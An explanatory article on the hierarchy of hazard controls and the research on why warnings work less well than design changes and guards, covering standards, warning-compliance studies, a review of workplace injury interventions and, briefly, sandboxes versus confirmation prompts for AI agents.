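# The hierarchy of hazard controls and why warnings rank below design changes

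## What the hierarchy ranks and where warnings fall in it

The hierarchy of controls ranks the ways to deal with a hazard, and safety engineers use it to choose among them. Removing the hazard comes first, fencing it off comes next, and warning people comes at or near the end. Employers, machine builders and armed forces each have their own version. These versions are largely the same at the top but differ at the bottom, where warnings fall.

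A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a moving blade or a command that deletes data. The draft second edition of ISO 12100, the machinery standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Putting a saw blade behind a screen makes the risk much smaller, even though the blade is just as sharp. A control is any measure that lowers the chance or the severity of harm from a hazard. ISO 12100 counts only injury and damage to health as harm. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a safety standard for military systems, also counts damage to equipment and property, a wider definition that more easily covers a deleted database.

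### A hand under a power press

A mechanical power press stamps parts out of sheet metal. The operator lays a piece of metal on the lower die and triggers the stroke, and a ram drives the upper die down onto it. If the operator's hand is still there, the ram crushes it. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), sets out the five ranks of hazard control used by CDC's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), each of which offers a way to protect the operator's hand.

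Elimination removes the hazard. A designer might change the product so that it no longer needs a stamped part, which would make the press unnecessary. Often this is impossible. Jensen (2007), in *Risk Reduction Strategies*, gives the example of a saw blade, whose teeth are a hazard but are also what make it cut. Similarly, a press too weak to crush a hand would be too weak to stamp steel.

Substitution replaces the hazard with something less harmful that does the same job. A laser cutter could make the same part without a ram, but it introduces a beam and hot fumes, and CDC advises employers to compare the new risks with the old ones before they switch. *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace* (1985), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a substitution that went wrong. Carbon tetrachloride replaced petroleum naphtha before people widely recognised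 that the new chemical was toxic too, and some of its replacements later came under suspicion.

Engineering controls are built-in features that separate people or assets from a hazard without relying on anyone's care. On a press, this can be a fixed guard around the die. It can also be a pair of buttons, described by Jensen, that the operator must press to start the stroke, so both hands are at a safe distance when the ram moves. According to CDC, the best engineering controls are part of the original equipment, need little action from the user, resist tampering and do not make the work harder. The last of these matters because a guard that slows the job gives people a reason to remove it.

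Administrative controls are rules, procedures, training and warnings, and they work only if people follow them. The press operator gets training, a written procedure, regular breaks and a sign warning them to keep their hands clear of the die.

Personal protective equipment is gear the worker wears for protection. Gloves, for example, help with the sharp edges of the sheet metal but do almost nothing against the ram.

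### What the order tracks

Going down the list, more of the hazard remains and people have to act correctly more often for the control to work. Elimination leaves no hazard, so nobody has to remember anything. A guard on a press leaves the ram at full force, but people have to act correctly only when they fit and inspect the guard. A warning sign also leaves the ram at full force, and the operator has to act correctly at every stroke.

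To illustrate how demanding that is, suppose an operator makes 5,000 strokes a shift and leaves a hand in the die only once in a million strokes. The operator would lose a hand about once every 200 shifts, or roughly once a working year. Two-hand buttons keep the press from moving while the operator's hand is in the die, even if the operator's concentration lapses.

Engineering controls still depend on people. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, notes in *Identify Control Options* that employers often need to combine controls, and that even an exhaust system, a standard engineering control, comes with training and periodic inspection. The fumes return if the fan stops, but the system relies on someone acting correctly less often than a warning does.

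Neither measure clearly separates the last two ranks, because a sign and a glove both leave the hazard unchanged and depend on the worker throughout the day. Jensen sorts controls into three levels: eliminating the hazard, designing for effectiveness with minimal human effort, and relying on human effort and behaviour. Warnings and protective equipment both belong to the third. A training chart titled *Hierarchy of Controls* keeps them separate but uses similar criteria: whether the control physically changes the workplace, requires somebody to do something, or requires workers to wear something.

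### The competing lists

This weak point at the bottom of the hierarchy largely explains why the published lists disagree about warnings. The main US national standard for managing workplace safety is Z10. Manuele (2014), in *Advanced Safety Management*, dates its approval to July 2005 and calls it the first US consensus standard of its kind for organisations of every size. University of Notre Dame's *Hierarchy of Controls* summarises its ranking. ISO 12100 gives machine designers three steps, both in the 2025 draft and in the 2010 edition, which Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces. Product-safety engineers shorten much the same three steps to "design, guard, warn".

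| List | Ranks, most preferred first | Place of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| NIOSH, from CDC | Elimination; substitution; engineering controls; administrative controls; protective equipment | Fourth of five, as administrative controls |
| Z10, from University of Notre Dame | Elimination; substitution; engineering controls; warnings and administrative controls; protective equipment | Fourth of five, by name |
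| MIL-STD-882E, from the Department of Defense | Elimination by design; design changes that reduce risk; engineered features and devices; warning devices; signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Alarms fourth of five, signs last |
| National Safety Council manual, from the Office of Technology Assessment | Elimination; guarding at the source; training; protective equipment | Not named; closest to training, third of four |
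| ISO 12100, from Standards Malaysia | Inherently safe design; safeguarding; information for use | Last of three |
| "Design, guard, warn" | Design; guard; warn | Last of three |

Warnings come last in lists written for designers and manufacturers, who can print a label but cannot make anyone wear gloves. Lists for employers add protective equipment below warnings, because an employer can hand out gloves and require people to wear them. No version of the hierarchy ranks warnings above guards.

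Military engineers rank a detector that sounds an alarm when a dangerous condition arises above a placard that is always on display. Ajslev, Møller and colleagues (2022) draw a similar line in *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact*, a study of Danish building projects. They class start-up alarms built into equipment as engineering controls, and signs and labels as administrative ones. This ranks alarms higher than their reliance on human action would justify, since someone still has to respond to them. But unlike a sign, an alarm is only active when there is a danger to warn about.

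Some of the lists are binding. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, European Union machinery law fixes the order, and a manufacturer may not leave a hazard to the instruction manual if an affordable design measure would remove it. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers grade the probability of an accident from "frequent" down to "eliminated", and they may not use the lowest grade on the basis of training, warnings or protective equipment, however extensive. An older version of the military hierarchy, reproduced in AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, barred written warnings as the only measure against the two most severe classes of hazard unless the programme had a specific waiver. MIL-STD-882E, which dates from 2012, says only that designers should avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone for such hazards.

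The measures adopted on site do not necessarily follow this ranking. Ajslev and colleagues followed 12 well-regarded safety coordinators for 107 working days and recorded 280 measures that the coordinators got adopted. About 54 percent were administrative controls, 35 percent were engineering controls, and two measures were eliminations. Refusals by contractors do not seem to explain this, since the reported shares imply that about a fifth of the coordinators' attempts failed for both administrative and engineering controls (though the coordinators may have stopped proposing measures they expected contractors to refuse). The study assumes that higher-ranked controls protect people better, and testing that assumption would require injury data.

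### How the order came about

The preference for engineering controls over protective equipment is much older than the pyramid on safety posters. In 1938 the American Standards Association published a standard for protective equipment with a commentary that used granite cutting as an example. It advised that drawing the dust off with an exhaust system was better than letting it fill the air and then protecting the worker from breathing it. By 1969 the association's successor had turned this advice into a rule. Employers were to prevent air contamination "as far as feasible" by engineering measures, and to use respirators where those were not feasible or not yet in place. OSHA copied the rule word for word into its first federal rules in 1971.

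A great deal of money then depended on how "feasible" was interpreted. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1985 report cites OSHA's estimates that, for a group of industries that used lead, compliance would cost nearly $130 million a year with engineering controls and about $78 million with respirators. For a tighter asbestos limit, the figures were $134 million and $54 million. Employers argued that the law should let them use respirators if these protected workers equally well. In February 1983 OSHA opened a review of the whole policy and received 132 comments. Employers broadly favoured free choice, and unions strongly opposed it. According to the report, nearly every safety professional at the earlier hearings agreed that engineering controls were preferable, but many argued that the principle did not apply to their own industry.

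The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that the cost gap was often substantial, but disputed that personal protective equipment worked "equally well". By one estimate, hearing protectors reduced noise in real workplaces by about a third as much as in the laboratory. In 40 to 70 percent of the inspections where OSHA inspectors measured excessive exposure, they also cited faults in the employer's respirator programme. Relying on respirators also leaves workers with no backup if the respirators fail, whereas a worker beside a ventilated process can still put one on if the fan fails.

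OSHA's approach varied by hazard. It kept engineering controls first for cotton dust, proposed respirators for intermittent exposure to the chemical ethylene dibromide, and told its inspectors not to cite employers who issued hearing protectors for noise up to 10 decibels over the limit. The dispute was about protective equipment, but the same economics apply to warnings. Both are cheap to provide and work only while people keep wearing the equipment or following the warning.

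In 2007 NIOSH launched Prevention through Design, an initiative to address hazards while equipment and workplaces are still being designed. According to CDC, elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to add to an existing process, but they may be the simplest and cheapest at the development stage. A warning therefore looks inexpensive by comparison partly because the machine has already been built.

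### Forcing functions

In *The Design of Everyday Things*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman describes a family of engineering controls called forcing functions, which make the next step impossible until a condition is met. He describes three kinds, all found in most homes.

An interlock makes operations happen in a safe order, or blocks them while a dangerous condition holds. A microwave oven will not start with its door open, and stops as soon as someone opens it. Under ISO's definition, an interlocking guard on a factory machine works the same way. The dangerous functions cannot run until the guard is closed, and opening the guard while they run triggers a command that brings the machine to a safe state.

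A lock-in prevents people from ending an operation too early. For example, briefly pressing the power button on a home computer usually starts an orderly shutdown instead of cutting the power immediately.

A lockout keeps people out of a dangerous place, or keeps a dangerous event from starting. British wall sockets have shutters over the live holes, and on the common design the shutters open only when the longer earth pin of a plug goes in, so a child with a hairpin meets plastic. (Factory "lockout/tagout" is something else: a maintenance worker locks the power off before starting a repair. The North Carolina Department of Labor's *What is meant by hierarchy of controls?* lists it under administrative and work practice controls, which makes sense, because somebody has to remember to fit the lock.)

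Forcing functions count as engineering controls because a mechanism checks the condition instead of a person. For example, a microwave oven shuts off when its door opens, which protects even someone who forgets that it is running.

A confirmation prompt, a message that holds an action until a person approves it, is an administrative control because its protection depends on someone reading the message and judging correctly every time. Like the microwave's door switch, it blocks an action until a condition is met, but the only condition it checks is a click, and a distracted person can click as easily as an attentive one. It is also subject to habituation, the decline in attention to a signal that is repeated without consequence. Researchers track the result with the override rate, the share of warnings that users dismiss to carry on. The software counterpart of the door switch is the hard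 stop, a block that the user cannot override at the point of use.

The same division applies to safeguards on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as running commands or sending messages. If an agent has to ask before it deletes a file, the file's safety depends on the person who answers. A sandbox enforces limits on which files, networks and programs a process can reach, so the agent cannot delete a file outside the sandbox even if someone approves the deletion.

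## Product warnings and when people follow them

Psychologists have studied warnings on consumer products for more than forty years, and they usually treat a warning as a message that has to get through several steps before it protects anyone. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes five steps for the person receiving the warning: attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, motivation, and behaviour. A rough calculation needs only four steps, in which the user notices the warning, understands it, believes it and acts on it.

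### The arithmetic of a warning

According to Conzola, in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, a message has to pass every stage before compliance follows. The probabilities therefore multiply:

P(success) = P(noticed) × P(understood | noticed) × P(believed | noticed, understood) × P(acted on | noticed, understood, believed)

The upright bar means "given", so each factor after the first counts only the people who got that far.

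In a hypothetical example, a drain cleaner's label tells users to wear gloves. Nine in ten users notice the instruction, nine in ten of those understand it, nine in ten of those believe it, and seven in ten of those who believe it put gloves on. Only 51% of users therefore wear gloves (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.51), and almost half use the product with bare hands, even though most people get through each step.

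Better printing does not help much. If every user noticed the instruction, the share who wear gloves would rise from 51 to 57 percent. If every user also understood and believed it, the share would reach 70 percent, because three in ten of them would still not wear gloves.

People use a drain cleaner more than once. If a user decided afresh each time, with the same 51 percent chance of wearing gloves, the chance of wearing them ten times in a row would be about 0.1 percent. Real users have habits, so it may be closer to the truth that 51 percent of people always wear gloves and 49 percent never do. Either way, about 49,000 of every 100,000 uses are bare-handed. If one bare-handed use in 1,000 causes a burn, and nobody would wear gloves without the label, the label cuts the number of burns from 100 to 49 at little cost. But the number of remaining burns grows with sales, whereas a cleaner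 that could not burn skin would cause none however many people bought it.

Measured values for the early steps vary widely. Wogalter and colleagues cite an experiment in which 98 percent of participants noticed a warning on the filing cabinet they were using. Comprehension can be much lower. Pepper (1989), in *Warning Signs*, a review for the University of Hawaii, reports a test of hazard symbols on about 4,000 consumers. Only 20 percent understood even the best symbols under strict marking, and 50 percent under lenient marking. If the probability of comprehension were 0.2, the drain cleaner's label would work 11 percent of the time. Miners did much better with mine-safety symbols, and 85 percent of them correctly interpreted 34 out of 40 messages. Pepper suggests that the danger of their work motivated them.

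### What compliance costs

The 0.7 in the example is the proportion of people who know they should wear gloves and do wear them. Much of the research on this last step, from knowing to doing, is about the effort it takes.

In the best-known experiment, people came to a doorway and found a sign saying that the door was broken and could injure them. *Human Factors in Product Recall Planning* (Arndt, Ayres and colleagues, 2001) credits the experiment to Wogalter and colleagues (1989) and reports that the sign had virtually no effect on what people did unless another door was only several feet away. People were presumably about as likely to notice, understand and believe the sign wherever the other door was, so the distance must have mostly affected whether they acted on it.

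Pepper describes a similar result from 1985, when Godfrey, Rothstein and Laughery tested warnings on a telephone, a copying machine, a drinking fountain and a doorway in an office. The warnings changed what people did, but compliance fell markedly when heeding them took more effort. McKenna (1988) tested the effect of effort in a laboratory for *Warning compliance*, an undergraduate thesis that Wogalter supervised. Participants doing a chemistry task read a warning to wear a mask and gloves, and fewer complied when doing so took more effort. Another person in the room could also raise or lower compliance by obeying or ignoring the warning, whether complying took a lot of effort or a little.

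Arndt and colleagues, who worked for an engineering consultancy, give two more examples. Signs about eye injuries in racquetball increased the use of goggles only when goggles were available beside the courts. Warnings on bottles of spray cleaner increased the use of gloves only when gloves came with the bottle. In both cases, the warning achieved little without a change in the equipment provided.

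Recall notices are warnings that ask owners to do something inconvenient, and they test compliance on a larger scale. A recall of coffee makers retrieved only 13 percent of them despite an extensive publicity campaign, and many owners who kept theirs were unwilling to give up their only coffee maker. A review of recalls between 1978 and 1983 found significantly greater compliance when the manufacturer offered to repair the product at the owner's home.

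People are more likely to follow a warning when ignoring it has immediate consequences. Occupational Health & Safety's *Why Warnings Fail* (2004) lists "out of order" and "road closed" signs among the most effective warnings, probably because anyone who ignores them soon finds that the machine or the road is unusable. For the same reason, campaigns for seat belts and motorcycle helmets largely failed until governments passed and enforced laws requiring their use. A crash is much worse than a fine, but a driver who doesn't wear a belt may go decades without crashing.

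Researchers disagree about how much a warning's wording matters. Arndt and colleagues find that colour and signal words, such as "danger" or "caution", have no consistent effect as long as the message is reasonably noticeable and clear. They also report that describing the injury as more severe changes how laboratory subjects judge the risk but generally not whether people comply. Wogalter and colleagues are more optimistic, citing studies in which more explicit warnings were associated with greater use of protective equipment. Even if they are right, better wording does not reduce the physical effort of complying, such as walking to a more distant door.

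### Habituation

The calculation above kept the probabilities fixed from one use to the next. In practice, they usually change for the worse as people gain experience with the product.

Suppose an unsafe way of using a tool causes an accident once in 1,000 uses. Someone who uses it that way 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of avoiding an accident. After seeing the warning 100 times without being hurt, that person has probably become habituated to it, as researchers have found that computer users do with software warnings. The warning was accurate, but to the user it looks the same as a false alarm. Occupational Health & Safety gives the example of highway signs that tell drivers to slow down for a work zone, followed by miles of orange barrels and no visible construction.

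Habituation affects belief as well as attention. Conzola reviews research consistently finding that the more familiar people are with a product, the less likely they are to see it as hazardous or to notice, read, recall or comply with its warnings. The consultant Marc Green calls this the "cry wolf" effect. Green writes in *The Psychology of Warnings* that experience makes it worse, so members of a diving team are the people most likely to ignore a "no diving" sign. The effect can also spread from one product to similar ones, or to every warning from the same source. A manufacturer that adds a label for a trivial hazard may therefore weaken the label for a serious one. Green describes a medicine bottle two and a half inches high with five warning labels, which a patient could read only by turning the bottle all the way round.

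In extreme cases, a warning can do more harm than good. *Warning* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Behavioral Decision Making, describes how this could happen even when the warning contains new and useful information. The warning draws attention to a risky behaviour that is usually rewarding, such as texting while driving. Someone might then try it, enjoy it and come to no harm, and people who learn from experience give too little weight to rare outcomes.

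Repetition does not always weaken a warning. Purmehdi (2016), in *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives*, notes that researchers disagree about whether frequent exposure helps people remember a warning or makes it less effective. He pooled estimates of the effect of exposure frequency and found a weak correlation of 0.12. Possibly people learn the message from the first few exposures and learn to ignore it after more.

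### What the pooled studies found

*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (Purmehdi, Legoux and colleagues, 2017) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into average effects. It pools 243 effect sizes from 66 articles, more than three times as many effect sizes as the largest earlier meta-analysis. It separates labels about using a product safely, such as those on chemicals, from labels that urge people to use less of a product or stop, such as those on cigarettes and alcohol. The effects are correlations, where 0 means the label made no difference.

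| Outcome | Safe-use labels | Labels to cut down or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Comprehension | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Recall | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Judgement | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Behaviour | 0.39 | 0.18 |

To illustrate the size of these effects, suppose that half of a group sees a label and that half of the whole group behaves safely. A correlation of 0.39 would then mean that about 70 percent of the people who see the label behave safely, compared with 30 percent of those who do not. A correlation of 0.18 would mean 59 percent compared with 41 percent.

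The two kinds of label have similar effects on attention, recall and judgement, and differ mainly in their effect on behaviour, so a researcher who measured only recall would miss the difference. Purmehdi had predicted this difference in a thesis, reasoning that one kind of label is harder to follow. Putting on gloves to use a chemical is a small inconvenience, while giving up cigarettes means losing the product altogether, and addiction makes this harder still.

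Purmehdi had also expected effects to shrink at every step from attention to behaviour. They roughly do for labels about cutting down, but for safe-use labels the effect on behaviour is the largest. This can happen even if people have to notice a warning before they can follow it, because the correlations are averages over different studies with different measures. They are not the conditional probabilities in the step model, so multiplying them together would be a mistake.

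These results show that warnings do change behaviour on average. Pepper was already overstating the case in 1989 when he wrote that "there is no evidence that warnings have any effect on behavior", since his own review included the office experiment in which people responded to signs. The effect varies a great deal, though, and the average depends on where researchers ran their experiments.

### In the laboratory and outside it

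Ayres, Wood and colleagues (1998), in *Effectiveness of Warning Labels and Signs*, separated more than 50 studies published since 1990 by whether they took place in the real world or in laboratories and other contrived settings. The observational studies often found no relationship between warning labels and people's behavior. They also discuss how hard it is to turn laboratory findings into practical safety benefits.

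Part of the reason is that a laboratory removes most of the obstacles described above. According to Visual Expert, a website with Green's writing on warnings, research subjects face none of the usual inconvenience of complying. They are not in a hurry, and the gloves are often already on the table. Taking part in a study also makes people think about safety, which is usually a minor concern when they are unblocking a sink. And a participant who sees a warning once has had no time to get used to it. If many of the pooled studies came from laboratories, the averages in the table probably overstate how well the same labels work in a kitchen or a workshop.

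An observational study can miss a label's small effect among the many other influences on behavior, so finding no relationship does not prove that the label is useless. Some field experiments do find effects. *The Effect of Graphic Warnings on Sugary-Drink Purchasing* reports a cafeteria test in which graphic warning labels reduced sugary drinks from 21.4 percent to 18.2 percent of drinks purchased, a relative fall of about 15 percent, because people bought water instead. Customers who heeded the label had an easy alternative, like someone at the broken door who had another door a few feet away. Most of the sugary-drink purchases still continued.

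### The reclining car seat

Most of these studies compare a warning with no warning or with another warning, but manufacturers often have options other than warnings. In *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*, Laughery and Wogalter discuss a hazard for which a warning, a redesign and an interlock are all available.

The front seats of most cars sold in the United States recline nearly flat. If a passenger lies back while the car is moving, the shoulder belt no longer touches the torso, and the restraint system becomes ineffective in a crash. Nearly all manufacturers warn about this in the owner's manual, but passengers may never see the warning because they have little reason to open the manual of someone else's car. Studies have found that most people are unaware of the hazard, although they understand it once somebody points it out. A dashboard label would reach more passengers,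 but a tired passenger on a long drive would still have to give up a nap to comply.

A redesigned seat would not recline to an unsafe angle. Laughery and Wogalter believe this is technically and economically feasible, though they give no cost figures. Manufacturers chose the warning instead because they believed that customers want seats that recline. They also argued that reclining seats have a safety benefit, since a drowsy driver can pull over and lie down.

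An interlock would preserve that benefit. In the version that Laughery and Wogalter describe, the car cannot be driven while a seat is reclined too far, and the seat will not recline while the engine is running. A drowsy driver can still stop, switch off the engine and sleep. Customers lose only the ability to recline in a moving car, which is the hazard. The safety argument for the warning therefore works against the redesign but not against the interlock, and manufacturers are left with the argument about what customers want. That reason is commercial but not necessarily bad, since buyers may resent an interlock and look for ways around it. Laughery and Wogalter accept that someone could defeat the mechanism or that a part could break. Otherwise, the interlock would protect even passengers who had never heard of the hazard.

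Their other example, a turkey fryer, is easier to resolve. It holds a large pot of hot oil on a tall, narrow, three-legged stand that a child or a dog can knock over. The manual tells owners to keep children and pets away. A fourth leg, shorter legs or a ring around the base would make the fryer more stable, and the two psychologists expect any extra cost to be modest. These changes take away nothing that owners want from the fryer, so it is hard to see why a manufacturer would rely on the manual.

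### Warnings as a supplement to design

Laughery and Wogalter reply to people who dismiss warnings as unreliable that this is a reason to rank them below design and guarding, but not to omit them. A power station needs a sign on its fence as well as the fence itself, because someone who understands the danger is less likely to climb over. Similarly, a more stable fryer still holds hot oil, so its owner should still know what a spill can do. For some products, manufacturers can do little besides warn. Conzola's examples are cleaning agents, garden products and medicines, which contain hazards that manufacturers cannot remove or effectively guard against.

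US product liability law broadly follows the same reasoning. A warning does not excuse an unsafe design where a reasonable safer one exists. A warning in the fryer's manual would therefore be a poor defence if a fourth leg would have prevented the accident. The car seat is a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether a seat that reclines less, or an interlock that some customers dislike, is a reasonable alternative.

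The law also gives manufacturers a reason to add warnings, since labels are partly meant to protect them against lawsuits. Pepper, who taught law, complained that courts regarded warnings as easy and cheap. As a result, Pepper argued, engineers had neglected other safety measures, and manufacturers had used so many warnings that all of them may have become less effective.

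## Workplace injuries: what comparisons of controls found

Most research on product warnings compares a label with no label. Workplace research can compare different kinds of control, because employers and insurers count injuries, and some employers have tried training where others changed the equipment. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) is a systematic review of such studies for the Campbell Collaboration, a research network that publishes reviews of social programmes. The review concluded that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches, which is consistent with the hierarchy of controls. Most of the individual studies support this conclusion, but some of the evidence is weaker than the conclusion implies.

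### How the reviewers sorted the evidence

The reviewers kept 100 studies of 120 interventions. Sixteen of the studies were randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the intervention. Thirty were controlled before-and-after studies, which compare the change in one group with the change in another but do not assign people at random. The other 54 counted injuries repeatedly before and after a change, sometimes with no comparison group.

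The reviewers classified each intervention by what it tried to change. Some targeted individuals' attitudes (through campaigns, teaching and group discussions), behaviour (through training and feedback) or physical fitness. Others targeted the organisation, either its "safety climate", the priority that people at a workplace give to safety, or structural conditions, which range from machine guards to laws and inspections. The last category was programmes that combined several approaches.

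These categories do not match the ranks of the hierarchy. The reviewers count elimination and substitution as engineering controls, so we cannot tell from their results whether removing a hazard works better than guarding against it. They also count a second pair of surgical gloves and a new uniform for New York firefighters as engineering controls, though both would be protective equipment, the lowest rank, on NIOSH's list.

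The table gives the main pooled results as odds ratios, along with two single trials. An odds ratio of 1 means the intervention made no difference. Because injuries are fairly rare, 0.5 means roughly half as many injuries. The range in brackets is the 95 percent confidence interval, and if it includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

| Approach and length of follow-up | Type of study | Odds ratio |
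|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls, up to 1 year | Controlled before-and-after | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.75) |
| Engineering controls, up to 1 year | One randomised trial | 0.72 (0.29 to 1.83) |
| Teaching and education, up to 1 year | Controlled before-and-after | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.46) |
| Group discussion, up to 1 year | Randomised trials | 0.67 (0.38 to 1.21) |
| Inspection and enforcement, 1 to 3 years | Controlled before-and-after | 0.95 (0.93 to 0.97) |
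| Inspection and enforcement, 1 to 3 years | One randomised trial | 0.99 (0.89 to 1.10) |
| Mixed individual and organisational measures, up to 1 year | Controlled before-and-after | 0.62 (0.40 to 0.96) |

The figure of 0.28 for engineering controls appears to come from only two studies, since combining their results reproduces it. One tested a safer knife for opening boxes. The other compared 14 hospitals that used redesigned bins for discarded needles and blades with 14 that did not. Injuries involving the bins fell steeply with the new design (odds ratio 0.18), but all injuries from needles and blades, taken together, fell much less (0.85).

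Training may look less effective than it is in these comparisons, because researchers usually judge an engineering control by the specific injury it is meant to prevent but often judge training by total injuries. About four in ten interventions in the review were measured against all injuries. A course that prevented half of all falls might barely change that total.

The randomised trial of an engineering control tested safety needles with Dutch nurses. The odds ratio for injury was 0.72 with the needles and 0.45 (0.15 to 1.31) in another arm, which the reviewers classify as a one-hour workshop. Both confidence intervals are too wide to show whether either intervention worked, or which worked better.

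### Box cutters and logging machines

Banco and colleagues (1997) tested a safer cutter and training against the same hazard, in shops whose young and inexperienced staff often cut themselves while opening boxes. One group got the safer cutter and a 15-minute lesson in using it. A second kept the old cutter and got a lesson of the same length. A third changed nothing.

The odds ratio for cuts relative to the third group was 0.91 (0.39 to 2.12) with the lesson alone and 0.51 (0.19 to 1.37) with the lesson and the new cutter. The lesson made little measurable difference, and the new cutter seems to account for most of the improvement. But neither result is statistically significant, and the group with the new cutter had only six injuries during follow-up.

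Bell (2002) found a larger effect among loggers in West Virginia. A logger who fells a tree with a chainsaw stands next to it as it falls. A feller-buncher is a vehicle that cuts the tree mechanically while the operator sits inside. In 11 companies that began using these machines, injury claims fell from 19.4 to 5.2 per 100 workers. Dyreborg and colleagues give an odds ratio of 0.27 (0.14 to 0.52) compared with the rest of the state's logging industry. In the hierarchy, this change is closer to substitution than to guarding because the machine replaces the chainsaw.

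West Virginia also tried to make logging safer, mainly through training. Its Loggers' Safety Initiative gave company representatives eight hours of training, along with site visits and financial incentives. The odds ratio for injury was 1.00, with an interval of 0.44 to 2.27, so the programme could have roughly halved injuries or doubled them. The results for machines were very different, but companies that can afford a feller-buncher may also differ from other logging companies in other ways that affect safety. The machines do not suit every site. According to *Human Factors Affecting Logging Injury Incidents in Idaho*, crews on slopes steeper than 40 percent in the US Inland Northwest still cut down most trees with chainsaws.

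### Controls that nobody has to choose

Dyreborg and colleagues found that engineering controls worked best when they did not require a "decision-to-use". Their main example is needlestick injuries, which can expose hospital staff to a patient's disease. Some needles have built-in protection, such as retracting after use, but a hospital that buys them still has to decide what to do with its old stock.

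Whitby and colleagues found that injuries fell by 51 percent after a switch to safety devices in which the old needles were withdrawn once staff had been trained. Smollen and colleagues found a fall of 80 percent after a similar switch to a safer butterfly needle, and the improvement lasted through 18 months of follow-up. Reddy and Emery found a fall of only 22 percent at an 800-bed hospital in Texas that introduced safety syringes and needle-free drips but left the older devices available.

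Choice could produce a gap like this. Suppose a safety needle halves the risk of injury whenever someone uses it. If staff choose it for 44 percent of injections, injuries fall by 22 percent (0.5 × 0.44 = 0.22). If the hospital throws the old needles away, staff use the new one every time and injuries fall by 50 percent. A warning label also loses much of its effect because people can choose whether to follow it, so the needle studies support the reasoning behind the ranking.

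Hospital staff can choose whether to use equipment for lifting patients. Schoenfisch and colleagues studied a medical center and a community hospital that introduced mobile lifts along with a policy of minimal manual lifting. Injuries did not change at the medical center. They fell at the community hospital, but staff there made little use of the lifts, and the reviewers suspect that people reported fewer injuries because each unit had started paying for its own workers' injuries.

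The statistical support for the "decision-to-use" finding is weaker than these examples suggest. When the reviewers pooled the studies with serial measures, the odds ratio was 0.58 for passive controls, which work without any decision by the user, and 0.55 for active ones. The two estimates are nearly identical, and the one for active controls is slightly better. The reviewers interpret this as a sign that passive controls work better, although the estimate for passive controls is only more precise. They also classify ceiling lifts inconsistently, first as controls that are independent of human behaviour and later as equipment that staff must decide to use.

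The finding therefore rests mainly on comparisons between separate studies, such as those of needles, which involved different devices in different hospitals. The reviewers rated Reddy and Emery's study as low quality. A French randomised trial more directly compared catheters with automatic protection, catheters with protection that staff had to activate, and ordinary catheters. The automatic type protected best against blood splashes, but the reviewers could not calculate the size of the effect.

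### When training and rules worked

Interventions aimed at individuals sometimes worked. Gregersen (1996) compared four ways of reducing road accidents among drivers at Televerket, the Swedish telephone company. Each method was tried on about 900 drivers, and another 988 served as a comparison group.

| Measure at Televerket | Odds ratio for accidents |
|---|---|
| Safety campaign with meetings, films and pamphlets | 1.39 (0.96 to 2.01) |
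| Nearly eight hours of driver training | 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) |
| Three one-hour group discussions | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.77) |
| Group bonus that shrank with each accident | 0.72 (0.53 to 0.96) |

The campaign, which most resembles a warning, did not reduce accidents. Training and discussion reduced them more than many engineering controls would. Some of these gains may have had other causes, because the company had agreed to follow up on suggestions from the discussion groups, and drivers who shared a bonus had a reason not to report accidents. Training did poorly in a randomised trial among about 4,000 US postal workers, where a programme to prevent back injuries that combined classes with individual coaching had an odds ratio of 1.11 (0.90 to 1.37).

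One of the largest reductions in the review came from protective equipment, the lowest rank in the hierarchy, combined with a strictly enforced rule. A Norwegian metal company required its workers to wear eye protection and dismissed those who still did not comply after two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, a drop of 93 percent, and stayed low for ten years. The study covered a single workplace and had no comparison group, but it suggests that measures near the bottom of the hierarchy can work very well if nearly everyone complies, which requires continuous supervision and a willingness to dismiss workers.

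Government inspectors rarely apply that much pressure to employers. In the pooled studies, enforcement reduced injuries by about 5 percent, with some signs of a larger effect when inspectors imposed penalties. Even a small reduction can prevent many injuries across a whole industry.

The effect of a new law seems to depend on which control it requires. Needlestick injuries fell by about a third after US legislation required safer devices. A federal rule requiring training in surface mines produced no convincing reduction in injuries. Bulzacchelli and colleagues found no detectable fall in deaths after the US adopted its lockout/tagout standard for servicing machines (odds ratio 1.05, 0.87 to 1.27). They suggest that many workplaces may not have followed the standard.

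### Gaps in the evidence

Dyreborg and colleagues rated the evidence for 50 of the 120 interventions as low quality and for only 38 as high quality. They could not check for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successes more readily than failures. Their search ended in July 2015, so the review leaves out more than a decade of later research.

The evidence is thinnest for administrative controls, the level of the hierarchy that includes warnings. The reviewers found only two studies of these controls and judged them insufficient to support a conclusion. One of the two, on robberies at small liquor stores, included better lighting, which is a physical change. The review has no separate category for warning signs and includes only two studies of safety campaigns. It supports ranking engineering controls above teaching and most training, but it does not directly compare machine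 guards with warning signs. Much of its best evidence comes from hospitals, where some health-care researchers have criticised the use of the ranking.

### Defeated machine guards

Throwing away the old needles worked because staff could not go back to them. People can often return to working without a machine guard, by removing it or by bridging the switch that detects whether it is closed. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) investigated how common this was in Germany in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*. About 1,000 safety experts completed a general questionnaire, and the researchers used a second one to analyse about 200 machines in detail.

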